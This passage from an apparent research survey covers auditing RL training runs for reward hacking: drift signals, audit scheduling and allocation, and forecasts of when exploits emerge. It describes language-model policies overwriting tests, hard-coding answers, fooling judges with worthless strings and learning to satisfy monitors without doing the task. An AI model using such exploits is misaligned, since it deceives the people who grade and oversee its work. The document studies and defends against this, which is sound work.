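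The policy's distance from its starting point is easy to compute. But to choose a warning level, the team would have to know the distance at which gold reward peaks, which depends on the judge. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, distance also grew roughly in proportion to training steps, so a distance threshold would act much like a date fixed in advance. A large distance is also not always bad. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a policy trained against a reward model designed to avoid overestimates moved far from its starting point and still performed well.

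A more direct signal would estimate how likely the policy is to use an exploit. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train one model to find weaknesses in a frozen reward model and a second to recognize the resulting answers from the reward model's internal activity. Averaging the second model's outputs over a checkpoint's rollouts could provide a drift signal. The second model learns from the exploits that the first one finds, so its accuracy on other kinds is uncertain. However, a detector trained in one domain did help to suppress exploits in others.

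Any drift signal can stop working if training also uses it as a penalty, because the policy may learn to satisfy the monitor without doing the task properly. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) observed this in some of its experiments.

### Estimating the probability of rare exploits

The research group EleutherAI tried to detect exploits while they were still too rare to appear in a normal sample. It used GPT-OSS-20b, a 20-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The tasks were coding problems, each with a checker that had a known flaw.

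The method is importance sampling, which makes a rare event common and then corrects for having done so. EleutherAI first trained a copy of the model on exploitative solutions without any reasoning. When the copy then solved problems with reasoning, its reasoning often led towards an exploit. The researchers gave the opening words of that reasoning to the original model and let it continue. Each exploit that followed counted in proportion to

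p(y)/q(y),

where y is the opening, p(y) is its probability under the original model, and q(y) is its probability under the copy. If the copy was 1,000 times as likely to begin that way, the exploit counted as one thousandth of an exploit.

EleutherAI compared these estimates with the actual rates, which it measured by running the model many times and checking the results automatically:

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
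|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

The early estimates were too low by a factor of between several hundred and about 100,000. A trigger set to go off at an estimated rate of 0.1% would have stayed silent until checkpoint 44, when the measured rate was already 6.6%. The estimates were also erratic. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimated rate fell by a factor of 1,000 while the measured rate rose. (An estimate can exceed 100% because a few openings may have very large weights.)

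The method failed early on because the borrowed openings headed towards an exploit from the start, while most early exploits came from reasoning that did not mention one. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the successful exploits had no words such as "cheat" or "bypass" in their reasoning, compared with 16.7% at checkpoint 44. EleutherAI says the early exploits looked accidental. A monitor that searches for stated intentions to cheat would probably miss many of them too.

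The estimate's trend was more useful than its level. For each type of exploit, EleutherAI measured how steeply the estimate rose over the first two or three checkpoints, and used that slope to predict whether the exploit rate would ever pass 10%. It scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen exploit type that later emerged had a steeper slope than one that did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.90 at the earlier cutoff and 1.00 at the later one. At the later cutoff, it dropped to 0.82 when the openings came from an unrelated model and to 0.52 when a prompted language model wrote them.

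EleutherAI warns that this test was too easy. It included only 16 cases, and the exploit emerged in 6 of them. Of the other 10, 8 came from control models that had never trained on exploits, so the method mostly had to tell models trained to cheat from models trained on something else. In a real run, auditors would have to predict which exploits a single policy will learn, possibly including some that nobody has thought of.

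EleutherAI also used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, because it allowed more experiments and gave smoother learning curves. In reinforcement learning, an exploit that first appears by chance and is then reinforced by the reward may spread much less predictably. The results support adding audits when the estimate rises, but not cancelling them when it is low.

### True, false and missed alarms in the worked example

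In the invented run, the value of a trigger depends on when the alarm comes. The table compares the even schedule with a reserve schedule and the repayment rule. The reserve schedule has a base of 20 audits and a burst of 200, and the team spreads the remaining audits evenly after an alarm. The repayment rule has a base of 50 audits, two checkpoints of 110 and four of 20.

| Schedule | Audits per checkpoint | Chance of having seen a hack by checkpoint 5 | By checkpoint 6 | By checkpoint 7 |
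|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 50 throughout | 61% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| Reserve, true alarm at 5 | 20 for four, 200, then 44 | 89% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| Reserve, false alarm at 2 | 20, 200, then 35 | 56% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| Reserve, no alarm | 20 throughout, 300 unused | 32% | 70% | 99% |
| Repayment, true alarm at 5 | 50 for four, 110 for two, then 20 | 79% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| Repayment, false alarm at 2 | 50, 110 for two, 20 for four, then 50 | 49% | 78% | 99% |

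A true alarm at checkpoint 5, when the hack rate is 1%, raises the chance that the auditors have seen the exploit by then from 61% to 89%. They have used 280 audits, 30 more than under the even schedule, and have 220 left to find out how far the exploit has spread.

A false alarm at checkpoint 2 wastes most of the 200 audits there, because the hack rate is still 0.1%. Afterwards the auditors have only 35 audits left for each checkpoint, and their chance of a sighting by checkpoint 5 is 56%, below that of the even schedule. A false alarm does more harm under the repayment rule, because the rule's low audit rate covers checkpoints 4 to 7, just as hacking rises sharply. Its chance of a sighting by checkpoint 6 is 78%, compared with 95% for the even schedule.

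With no false alarms, the reserve schedule beats the even one at checkpoint 5 only if the signal goes off there more than about 52% of the time. A signal that responds only to common exploits would not go off that often, but it could still help soon after. If it first went off at checkpoint 6, when the hack rate is 4%, a burst of 200 audits would almost certainly find a hack.

In the case with no alarm, auditors can find the exploit only through the base of 20 random audits per checkpoint. These audits give them a 70% chance of seeing it by checkpoint 6 and a 99% chance by checkpoint 7. With a base of 5, the chances would be 26% and 67%. With no base, the auditors would never examine a rollout, however common the exploit became.

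A trigger therefore needs to be combined with a minimum number of random audits, to help catch exploits that do not raise the signal. The same problem arises in stream learning, where a common way to save labels is to request them only for low-confidence predictions. Korycki and Krawczyk (2021) warn in *Mining Drifting Data Streams on a Budget* that changes among high-confidence predictions may then go undetected. Their own strategy adds randomness to the selection.

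At least one large training run also included regular checks. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, describes searching the training environments for exploits beforehand and then auditing the policy's work throughout reinforcement learning, because the policy might discover shortcuts that the search had missed. An automatic grader also removed the reward from confirmed hacks. Their logged share stayed below 2%, though that figure excludes any hacks the developers' system could not confirm.

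The auditors should draw the floor's random audits from all the rollouts the judge passes, including those with the lowest signal. Otherwise they can learn how many alarms are false but not how many hacks raise no alarm. If random audits keep finding hacks while the signal is low, the team should stop relying on the signal and spread the reserve over the remaining checkpoints.

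## The case for allocating audits as a bandit problem

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options without knowing in advance how valuable each one is. Each choice reveals a little about the chosen option, so the learner has to balance testing uncertain options against repeating the best one found so far. When allocating audits, each choice is where to spend one audit. The options are training stages, or groups of rollouts within a stage, such as coding tasks and factual questions. The value of an audit could be the number of hacks it finds or how much it reduces uncertainty about the judge's error.

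Supporters of the bandit approach want to use the results of earlier audits to choose where later ones go. A bandit method can work from gold labels alone, while a trigger needs a separate drift signal. But the team has to define exactly what an audit is worth, and different definitions lead to very different schedules.

### Choosing the payoff

Suppose a run has four equally long stages, in which the judge is wrong about 1%, 2%, 10% and 40% of rollouts. A team with 500 audits would find the most errors, about 200 on average, by using them all in the last stage. An even split would find about 66. But auditing only the last stage reveals nothing about the others, so a team that wants to know the judge's average error over the run needs audits in every stage.

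*Adaptive Neyman Allocation* (2023) makes a similar distinction. Standard bandit methods maximize total payoff. Best-arm identification methods look for the best option. When there are three or more options, these methods test the weaker ones less and so measure them less precisely. Adaptive stratified sampling, which is closest to auditing for measurement, tries to minimize the error of an estimate.

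The payoff also affects which rollouts to audit within a training step. In GRPO, a hack gets the largest advantage when few other answers to the same prompt pass. In a group of 16 answers that all compile, its advantage is 3.75 if it is the only pass and 0.56 if it is one of 12. Li and colleagues therefore audit the groups with the fewest passes first, because a label there reverses the most reinforcement. They contrast this with earlier work that favoured groups with more passes in order to estimate the training signal more precisely.

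In the LeetCode environment, auditing low-pass groups first brought hacking close to zero within about ten steps. Auditing groups in random order, with the same penalty and the same share of passes audited, left hacking at 36–52% in the last ten steps. Auditing low-pass groups first also used about half as many labels, because there were fewer passes to audit once hacking fell.

Finding errors does not always improve training. Wang, Lu and colleagues use a majority vote as the judge, and they point out that a true label changes nothing when the vote was already right. Their method first predicts which votes are unreliable, then requests labels where a correction should change the policy's update most.

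### Neyman allocation

For measuring the judge's average error, statisticians have known the best allocation since work by Jerzy Neyman in 1934. Let W_h be the share of rollouts in stage h, s_h the standard deviation of the judge's errors there, and n_h the number of audits. If auditors draw rollouts at random within each stage, the variance of the estimated average is the sum over stages of

W_h² s_h² / n_h.

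*TS-Neyman* (2026) shows how to minimize this sum one audit at a time. Raising n_h from k to k + 1 lowers it by W_h² s_h² / [k(k + 1)]. Auditors can start with one audit per stage and give each further audit to the stage where the reduction is largest. With many audits, the reductions become nearly equal across stages, which happens when n_h is proportional to W_h s_h. For a budget of B audits,

n_h = B × W_h s_h / (W_1 s_1 + W_2 s_2 + …).

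If an error counts as 1 and a correct verdict as 0, a stage h with error rate p has a standard deviation s_h = √(p(1 − p)). The table applies this to the four stages and compares the resulting allocation with those for two other goals. Making the least precise stage estimate as precise as possible requires allocating audits in proportion to s_h² instead.

| Stage | Error rate | Standard deviation | Audits to measure the average | Audits to measure every stage equally well | Audits to find the most errors |
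|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.099 | 48 | 14 | 0 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.140 | 68 | 27 | 0 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.300 | 146 | 125 | 0 |
| 4 | 40% | 0.490 | 238 | 334 | 500 |

The true average error is 13.25%. With Neyman allocation, the estimate has a standard error of about 1.15 percentage points, compared with 1.34 for an even split of 125 audits per stage. An even split would need about 680 audits in total to reach the same standard error as Neyman allocation.

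With equally long stages, the even split's variance exceeds Neyman's by the variance of the s_h values divided by B, so the benefit of Neyman allocation depends on how much the standard deviations differ. If the four error rates were 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, the standard deviations would all lie between 0.4 and 0.5, and Neyman allocation would save less than 1% of the audits.

A schedule that is good for measurement can be poor for early warning. In the invented run of 10 checkpoints, Neyman allocation for the average hack rate gives about 7 audits to each of the first two checkpoints and 114 to the eighth. Auditors would then have a 29% chance of seeing a hack by checkpoint 5, compared with 61% under the even schedule.

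### Learning the unknown deviations

Neyman's formula requires the standard deviations, which depend on the error rates that the auditors are trying to measure. The auditors could estimate the standard deviations from a small pilot, but those estimates can be misleading. If 20 audits of a stage find no errors, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the formula would give that stage no more audits, even though the result is compatible with an error rate of nearly 14%.

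Adaptive stratified sampling updates the estimates as labels arrive. Alexandra Carpentier and Rémi Munos analysed a method of this kind in *Finite-Time Analysis of Stratified Sampling for Monte Carlo* (2011). It adds an optimism bonus, which treats each stage as more variable than it looks until there are enough labels to rule that out. In a simple version, the next audit goes to the stage with the highest value of

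(W_h / n_h) × (ŝ_h + c/√n_h),

where ŝ_h is the estimated standard deviation and c sets the size of the bonus.

Suppose 20 pilot audits in each of the four stages find 0, 0, 2 and 8 errors, and c is 0.5. The fourth stage has the highest score, so it gets the next audit. The scores of the third and fourth stages fall as they get more audits. If their estimated deviations stay the same, the first two stages get another audit once the third has had 65 in total and the fourth 97. Without the bonus, the first two stages would never get another audit.

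*TS-Neyman* instead uses posterior sampling, in which the learner draws a plausible value for each unknown quantity and acts as if the draw were correct. A stage with few labels has a wide range of plausible values, so it sometimes gets a high draw and therefore more audits.

### How training breaks the standard model

These methods assume that the learner can return to any option at any time. But training stages arrive in order, so auditors must decide how many audits to use in stage 1 before they know how variable stage 4 will be.

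Saving rollouts solves this problem for measurement. If developers store a random sample from every checkpoint, auditors can run a pilot on each sample after training and use the remaining audits on the checkpoints whose results vary most. But these labels come too late to correct updates already made to the policy.

Auditors who want to intervene during training need options that are available at every checkpoint, such as different types of task, and the error rates for these options change as the policy learns. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) addresses a similar problem, choosing which prompts should get more rollouts. At each training step, its method generates a few pilot rollouts for each candidate prompt, then more only for prompts whose rewards vary. An automatic reward scores these pilots, whereas having humans audit them would use up the audit budget.

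Bandit algorithms usually handle changing payoffs by discarding or down-weighting old results. A sliding-window bandit uses only the most recent labels. A discounted bandit keeps all labels but multiplies the weight of each old one by a factor γ, less than 1, at every new checkpoint. With 50 audits per checkpoint and γ = 0.5, the total weight of all labels never exceeds that of 100 new ones.

Forgetting old labels faster keeps the estimates current but makes them noisier. If auditors divide 50 audits per checkpoint equally among five types of task, a window of two checkpoints holds only 20 labels per type. With a true hack rate of 4%, those 20 audits would find no hacks 44% of the time. Even this short window would lag in the invented run. Just before checkpoint 7, the estimated hack rate would be about 2.5%, the average for checkpoints 5 and 6, when the true rate was about to reach 15%.

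Corrections also change the payoffs of later audits, and neither ordinary bandit methods nor regret accounts for this. If the payoff is the number of hacks found, a team that finds one hack at checkpoint 5 and removes the exploit scores 1, while a team that lets the exploit spread and uses all 500 audits at checkpoint 10 scores about 400. The quality of the final policy would be a better payoff, but developers learn it only at the end of a run, too late for a bandit method to use it in allocating that run's audits.

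### Correcting for selective audits

Auditing suspicious rollouts at a higher rate than the rest inflates the measured error rate. Suppose a checkpoint has 1,000 rollouts, and a monitor flags 100 of them. The judge is wrong about 50 of the flagged rollouts and 9 of the others, so its true error rate is 5.9%. Auditors check each flagged rollout with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/18, which gives about 50 audits in each group. On average, they find 25.5 errors in 100 audits, so the naive estimate of the error rate is 25.5%.

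Inverse-probability weighting removes this bias by dividing each result by its audit probability. The learner in label-efficient prediction weighted its losses the same way. Here the two groups have different audit probabilities and therefore different weights.

| Group | Rollouts | True errors | Audit probability | Expected errors found | Weight of each | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
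| Flagged | 100 | 50 | 1/2 | 25 | 2 | 50 |
| Others | 900 | 9 | 1/18 | 0.5 | 18 | 9 |

The estimated total averages 59 errors in 1,000 rollouts, or 5.9%, over many repetitions, but a single estimate can be well off. Each error found among the unflagged rollouts raises the estimate by 1.8 percentage points. If the audit probability were 1%, each would raise it by 10 points.

Adaptive choice can also bias the results within a single stage. Suppose auditors check 10 rollouts, and check 40 more only if they find a hack. At a true hack rate of 4%, they find no hacks in the first 10 about two thirds of the time and record a rate of zero. Their average estimate is about 1.9%, less than half the true rate. Weighting cannot correct this, because the remaining rollouts had no chance of an audit when the first 10 were clean. The auditors would have to keep checking some of them at random, with a known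 probability.

Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, prove that naive averages of selected audits can settle on the wrong value even with unlimited audits. They recommend recording the audit probability for every item and keeping a minimum audit rate in every segment. Their estimator starts from the judge's average score and adds the weighted average difference between human and judge scores. Because the judge scores every item, the audits need to measure only the judge's error.

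Even when the policy changes, the weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the error rate among the rollouts the run produced, as long as the audit decision depends only on information available before the label. But it does not predict the error rate of the next checkpoint.

### Savings with fixed populations

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* combines these ideas in a method called AAELI. Items arrive one at a time, and several language models score each one. AAELI uses earlier human labels to estimate the standard deviation of the labels for such an item, then sets the audit probability in proportion to that estimate, subject to a minimum. Its confidence interval remains valid however often people check it, so they can stop as soon as it is narrow enough.

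In simulations with 10,000 items, changing only the audit rule from uniform to adaptive reduced the number of labels needed to reach an interval 6 percentage points wide by 10.4%. The simulations also compared complete methods that compute one interval at the end. At audit rates of 5%, 10% and 15% (about 500, 1,000 and 1,500 labels), AAELI's intervals were 7.0, 4.9 and 3.9 points wide, compared with 7.4, 5.2 and 4.2 points for a standard method with uniform auditing. If width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, these differences correspond to saving roughly 10–15% of the labels, though some of the gain comes from better use of the judges' scores. When people could check the interval continuously, AAELI needed the fewest labels at all three rates, and its relative savings were larger at smaller budgets.

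Checking results continuously takes more labels than checking them once. On real human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, AAELI needed about 870 labels to measure a judge's agreement with people to within 5 points. The best competing method needed about 1,100. A team that looked at the results only once could get the same precision from about 360 random labels.

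Ao and colleagues had a different goal, which was to find the best of several service configurations with 95% confidence. In one simulation with four configurations, an adaptive audit rule was as accurate as a fixed audit rate and cost about 10% less. A procedure that used only the judge never found the best configuration.

In their other simulations, the savings depended heavily on the setting. In one, Neyman-style auditing cut total costs by 48–50% compared with a constant rate. In another, the gap between judge and human scores was five times as variable in one half of the items as in the other. An audit rule given this information saved 21.2%, but a rule that had to estimate it saved only 7.8%. A team with a few hundred audits would also have to estimate how variability differs across its items.

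Neither study involved a policy in training. Ao and colleagues compared fixed configurations, and AAELI's guarantees assume items come from an unchanging source.

### Adaptive labelling during training

No published experiment appears to have used a bandit method to divide a fixed number of human audits among the stages of a training run. The closest work comes from preference training. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) analyse a bandit model in which the learner asks for comparisons that reduce uncertainty about the reward differences most relevant to improving the policy. They prove an upper bound on total regret over T rounds that grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), where β balances reward against straying from familiar answers. With β = 1, the bound on average regret per round falls as 1/T^(1/3), so reducing it tenfold takes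 1,000 times as many rounds.

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) tested adaptive labelling on policies with 1 to 8 billion parameters. At each step, the policy wrote 20 answers to every prompt, and several reward models each voted for the best one. Prompts with high disagreement went to an oracle, a separate, larger reward model standing in for a human. The voting models labelled the rest. A control experiment on the 1-billion-parameter model sent the same share of prompts to the oracle but chose them at random. Averaged over three random seeds, choosing prompts by disagreement produced better policies at every label budget tested with both methods.

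AERO's results seem to conflict with AAELI's. In the AAELI simulations, auditing where judges disagreed was markedly worse than uniform auditing. This may be because the two papers use human labels for different purposes. AERO uses them to improve the reward models, and disagreement shows where those models can still improve. AAELI uses them to measure an average, and for that purpose the variability of the human labels matters more than the judges' disagreement.

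AERO chose which prompts to label but had little control over when. It split each batch into a high-disagreement and a low-disagreement group, so it could not save many labels for later batches. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it sent about 53% of prompts to the oracle in the first 100 steps, 49% in the next 200 and 47% in the last 200, which is close to an even schedule. The experiment measured how often a judge preferred the policy's answers, not whether the policy was hacking the reward.

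*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain. Its method, which chooses comparisons by how informative they are expected to be, used fewer than 20,000 labels to match a policy trained on 200,000 labels collected in advance. But the method also updated the reward model throughout training and changed the learning algorithm, so the choice of comparisons may account for only part of the improvement.

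Li and colleagues tested an adaptive rule against reward hacking in a pilot run. The rule estimated how many hacks each kind of group contained and chose how many passes to audit in each. Its payoff was the reduction in the advantage left on hacks at each step. It did better on this measure than the fixed low-pass rule in every phase of training, but the hacking rate in the last part of the run was 48%, compared with 31% under the fixed rule. One pilot is weak evidence against adaptive auditing in general, but it shows that a rule can increase the immediate payoff of its audits and still produce a worse policy.

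## When reward exploits emerge and whether the onset can be forecast

The choice between concentrated, even and adaptive schedules depends largely on how widely onsets vary and whether anyone can forecast them before training begins.

### Measured onset times

Countdown-Code and the LeetCode environment in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* both let the policy tamper with its tests. Other experiments use language models as judges, and Wang, Hao and colleagues gave theirs a known bias. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a policy on mathematics problems with three different reward models. Without rules on answer format, the policy learned to append an unrelated problem it could already solve, and the reward models gave the result the maximum score.

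*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) also used mathematics problems, and some of its judges accepted worthless answers such as a lone "{". Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a simpler exploit, in which the policy earned extra reward for using a particular word, such as "silver", that its instructions never mentioned.

| Environment | Policy | What counts as onset | Onset |
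|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown-Code | Qwen2.5-7B, after fine-tuning on data with 1.2% cheating | Visible rise, no fixed threshold | Within 100 steps |
| LeetCode, overwriting tests | Qwen3-4B | Visible rise, no fixed threshold | About 80–100 steps |
| Rubric judge with a planted bias | Qwen3-4B | Score gap and share of biased answers both pass a threshold | Steps 68 to 478 in six runs, none in two |
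| Mathematics, reward models | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Judge's reward reaches its maximum or test accuracy collapses | 50–100 steps with two judges, after step 400 with the third |
| Mathematics, judges that accept worthless strings | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Rise of 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations | Steps 40 to 60 in six runs with two planted strings |
| Planted word | Llama-3.2-1B | Half of outputs contain the word | 11 to more than 100 steps, depending on the word |

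The choice of threshold can greatly change the measured onset. Wang, Hao and colleagues dated each onset with 12 combinations of thresholds. In a run that rewarded a particular answer format, the onset ranged from step 301 to step 443. In another run, where the exploit spread abruptly, all 12 dates fell between steps 91 and 95. Step counts are also hard to compare across experiments because the steps differ in size. A step had 256 rollouts in the LeetCode runs and 128 in the planted-word runs.

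Some runs never develop a reward exploit. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models in Countdown-Code without the contaminated fine-tuning data, and only two learned to hack. A forecast therefore has to include the probability that no exploit emerges.

Almost all these measurements come from small research models. *SimHack* cites Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking in production reinforcement learning as another case in which a rare hack emerged during training and was rapidly amplified, but that does not show that hacking begins at similar steps in large production runs.

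Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) argue in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* that the model learns to assess whether an answer is correct and predict whether the judge will accept it before hacking becomes visible.

### Why growth is slow and then fast

Training can reinforce an exploit only after the policy has produced it. If each rollout contains the exploit with probability p and a step has N rollouts, the exploit appears Np times per step on average. Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its LeetCode answers. At that rate, a step of 256 rollouts contains about 0.23 attempts on average, or roughly one every four steps.

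Each rewarded attempt at an exploit makes another attempt slightly more likely, so training reinforces the exploit more often and its growth accelerates. Growth slows once nearly every rollout contains the exploit, because those rollouts then no longer score above their group's average.

In the planted-word runs, the share of outputs containing "silver" stayed near zero at first, then climbed to about half over roughly 20 steps. The variation in the hidden reward among rollouts for the same prompt, which GRPO needs to reinforce the word, peaked within two steps of when the share reached about half.

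Prime Intellect also asked the model for stories about an ancient forest and rewarded a different word in each run:

| Rewarded word | Share of outputs before training | Steps until half the outputs contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |

Rarity delayed the exploit but did not prevent it. The word "Tuesday" has little to do with ancient forests, yet it appeared in 47.7% of outputs by step 100, and its frequency was still rising.

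The same proportional drop in starting frequency added more delay for rarer words. "Midnight" was a fifth as common as "forgotten" at the start and took 7 steps longer to take off. "Copper" was a fifth as common as "midnight" and took 27 steps longer. If growth were exponential from the beginning, each fivefold drop would add the same number of steps. If an exploit instead takes off only after a fixed number of rewards, a fivefold drop would make the wait about five times as long. The results lie between these two cases.

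The onset of a rare exploit is hard to forecast because its starting rate is hard to measure. The three lowest rates in the table match one, two and three occurrences in 640 outputs. One occurrence in 640 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.9%. If the time to onset is inversely proportional to the starting rate, a forecast based on one occurrence is uncertain by a factor of more than 200.

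### Forecasting which exploit comes first

Lyu and colleagues found that they could often predict the first exploit from two measurements made before training. One is how often the policy writes a particular string, and the other is how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Multiplying both by the number of rollouts per step gives the string's *exposure*, or the expected number of rewards it earns per step at the start:

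exposure = N × (share of outputs with the string) × (judge's false-positive rate).

At the start of one run, 2.13% of the policy's outputs contained a confident claim that the answer was correct, and the judge accepted that claim on 61% of problems. Multiplying these rates by the 256 rollouts per step gives an exposure of 3.33. The judge accepted a second string on 90% of problems, but only 0.59% of outputs contained it, so its exposure was 1.35. Use of the first string rose sharply at step 60, while use of the second never did.

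In the main experiment, an exploit took off in 12 of the 33 runs with planted strings. The string with the highest exposure was the first to take off in all 12. The string that the judge accepted most often was first in only 6 of them, and the string that the policy wrote most often was first in only 2.

Exposure also gave a rough date. The onset steps in those 12 runs fit the formula

onset step ≈ 281 / exposure^1.03,

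so doubling the exposure roughly halves the wait. This suggests that an exploit takes off after a certain number of rewards. The winning strings had earned between 234 and 804 by then.

Lyu and colleagues then recorded predictions for ten further runs. They named the first exploit correctly in nine, and all nine onsets fell within the predicted 90% windows. But the windows were wide. For an exposure of 3.33, the central prediction was step 82 and the window ran from step 44 to step 153. In the six runs with only two planted strings, the onset came at 62–73% of the predicted step, so auditors who concentrated their checks around the central prediction would have been late in all six.

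This kind of forecast needs few human audits. The researchers tested each string on 471 problems, sampled 4,000 answers from the starting policy for each level of difficulty, and used simple rules to recognize the strings, so a person does not have to check them. But the method covers only exploits that someone has already listed, and it predicts only the first to take off. In three of four runs, the second planted string took over by the end, after taking off 10, 20 or 130 steps later than the first.

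The researchers also had to plant the strings by fine-tuning the policy on them. In the original model, only 19 of 174,760 answers matched any of the 14 known types of exploit. In runs without planted strings, no exploit rose sharply in frequency within 300 steps.

### Difficulty, the judge and earlier training

The same exploit can emerge sooner on hard problems, because a hack gets a larger advantage in GRPO when few other answers pass. With eight rollouts per prompt, the advantage is

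√(7(1 − q) / 8q),

where q is the share of rollouts the judge accepts. The more easily fooled judges in the runs by Lyu and colleagues accepted about 20% on hard problems and 65% on easy ones, which gives advantages of about 1.9 and 0.7.

The researchers tested this with 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems. In seven pairs, an exploit became common on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* similarly reports that adding easier problems can reduce hacking.

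In Prime Intellect's experiments, "silver" spread through the policy's outputs soonest when the policy earned the ordinary reward either almost never or from the start. When it had to pass every formatting check to earn that reward, which it almost never did, half of its outputs contained "silver" after 38 steps. When it had to pass only the easiest check, which it did from the start, this took 47 steps. With rewards that improved more gradually, it took 58 to 77 steps.

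How the rewards were combined may explain why an easy task gave no protection there. The planted word earned a bonus on top of the ordinary reward, so using it increased the total even after the policy had mastered the task. In the mathematics experiment, an exploit earned no more than a correct answer. Easy problems are therefore most likely to help when an exploit earns no more than a correct answer does.

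Changing the judge can shift the onset by hundreds of steps, as Rahman and colleagues found with their three reward models. Wang, Hao and colleagues found that the relation between the exploit and good work matters too. During the first 60 steps, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones. Hacking began at steps 460 and 478 in the two runs that rewarded it. Features that were about equally common in both groups led to hacking between steps 68 and 116. Ordinary training probably makes the second kind more common even before the policy starts to exploit it. (With only six runs, this is a tentative explanation.)

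Earlier training also affects the onset. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% contained cheating. In all three, hacking rose most slowly with the 5% mixture. One model's hack rate eventually reached about 80% with every mixture, so the amount of cheating data affected the timing of its hacking more than the final rate.

### How SimHack simulates a run

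*SimHack* combines many of these influences in a simulator. The researchers recorded 325 real runs with 33 recipes, then fitted the simulator to a few of them and tested its forecasts on others. A recipe specifies the starting model, the order of the prompts and settings such as the learning rate. The runs used Qwen models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters and LeetCode problems. In all but 20 runs, the exploit was to overwrite the tests. In those 20, it was to hard-code the answers to the examples in the prompt. The researchers define onset as the first step at which at least half of rollouts are hacks.

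The simulator does not model the policy's parameters. For each prompt, it stores the probabilities of three outcomes: a correct solution, a hack, or anything else. A simulated training step has three stages:

1. The simulator selects prompts according to the recipe and draws outcomes at random from their stored probabilities.
2. It converts each outcome's reward into an advantage, as GRPO does.
3. It updates the probabilities for every prompt, including those outside the batch, because learning to hack on one problem can encourage hacking on others.

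In simplified form, the update is

S_(t+1) ∝ α(B_t) × S_t + β(B_t),

where S_t contains the current probabilities and B_t the outcomes just drawn. The factor α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and β adds new ones. The full version updates the log-odds of a correct solution or a hack relative to the third outcome. If Δ_t is the change in log-odds since the start, then

g_t = A_t × Δ_t + b_t,

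M_(t+1) = m × M_t + (1 − m) × g_t,

Δ_(t+1) = Δ_t + ρ_t × M_(t+1).

The terms A_t and b_t depend on the sampled outcomes and correspond to α and β. The constant m smooths the updates from step to step, and ρ_t follows the learning rate. The researchers fit these effects to a few real "reference" runs, then simulate the new recipe many times. Each simulation gives a different onset, so the result is a distribution of onsets.

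### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main test, the researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of one recipe with the smaller model. They then used it to forecast eight recipes for the larger model, which they had also run ten times each. For comparison, they used five real runs of each recipe to predict the other five.

| Method | Average error in the median onset | Loss for the early end of the range | Rank correlation across recipes |
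|---|---|---|---|
| Five real runs | 23.5% | 8.3% | 0.67 |
| SimHack | 11.3% | 7.9% | 0.85 |

The first row shows how much repeated runs of the same recipe differ. Using one group of five runs to forecast the median onset in the other group gave an average error of 23.5%. The error was 45% for the recipe that left the most hack-prone prompts until last.

The comparison overstates the simulator's advantage over real runs. Each test splits the same ten runs into two halves, so if one half has a late median, the other tends to have an early one. A forecast at the centre of all ten would have roughly half the error of one half predicting the other. SimHack's error is also about half that of one half predicting the other, which is still impressive for a forecast made without any of those runs.

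One of the eight recipes has an error of exactly zero under both methods. It used a lower learning rate, and its runs probably rarely reached the 50% threshold. The evaluation assigns runs that never reach the threshold the last training step as their onset, which makes them easy to predict. Without this recipe, the average errors are 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the five real runs.

The simulator had almost no advantage in forecasting the early end of the range, defined as the step by which a fifth of runs had reached the onset. The measure penalized late forecasts more heavily than early ones. SimHack did better than the real runs for four recipes and worse for three. This part of the forecast would matter to auditors because they are most likely to miss an unusually early onset.

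The runs also show that the starting hack rate alone does not predict onset. A policy that hacked more often before training could take much longer to reach 50% than one that hacked less. This is compatible with the exposure results because those compared strings within runs that shared a starting policy and training settings, while *SimHack* compares runs in which those conditions changed.

Exploits emerged earlier with more rollouts per prompt, presumably because the policy had more chances to find them at each step. They also emerged earlier when prompts ran from easy to hard than in many other orders. The researchers suggest this is because the hard prompts then arrive together late in the run, when few correct solutions compete with the hacks.

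A team could use such forecasts to change the training run. The researchers simulated many prompt orders, chose four that looked promising and tested them in real training. On average, the onset of reward exploits came 96.6% later with these orders than with four standard ones.

### What the forecasts leave out

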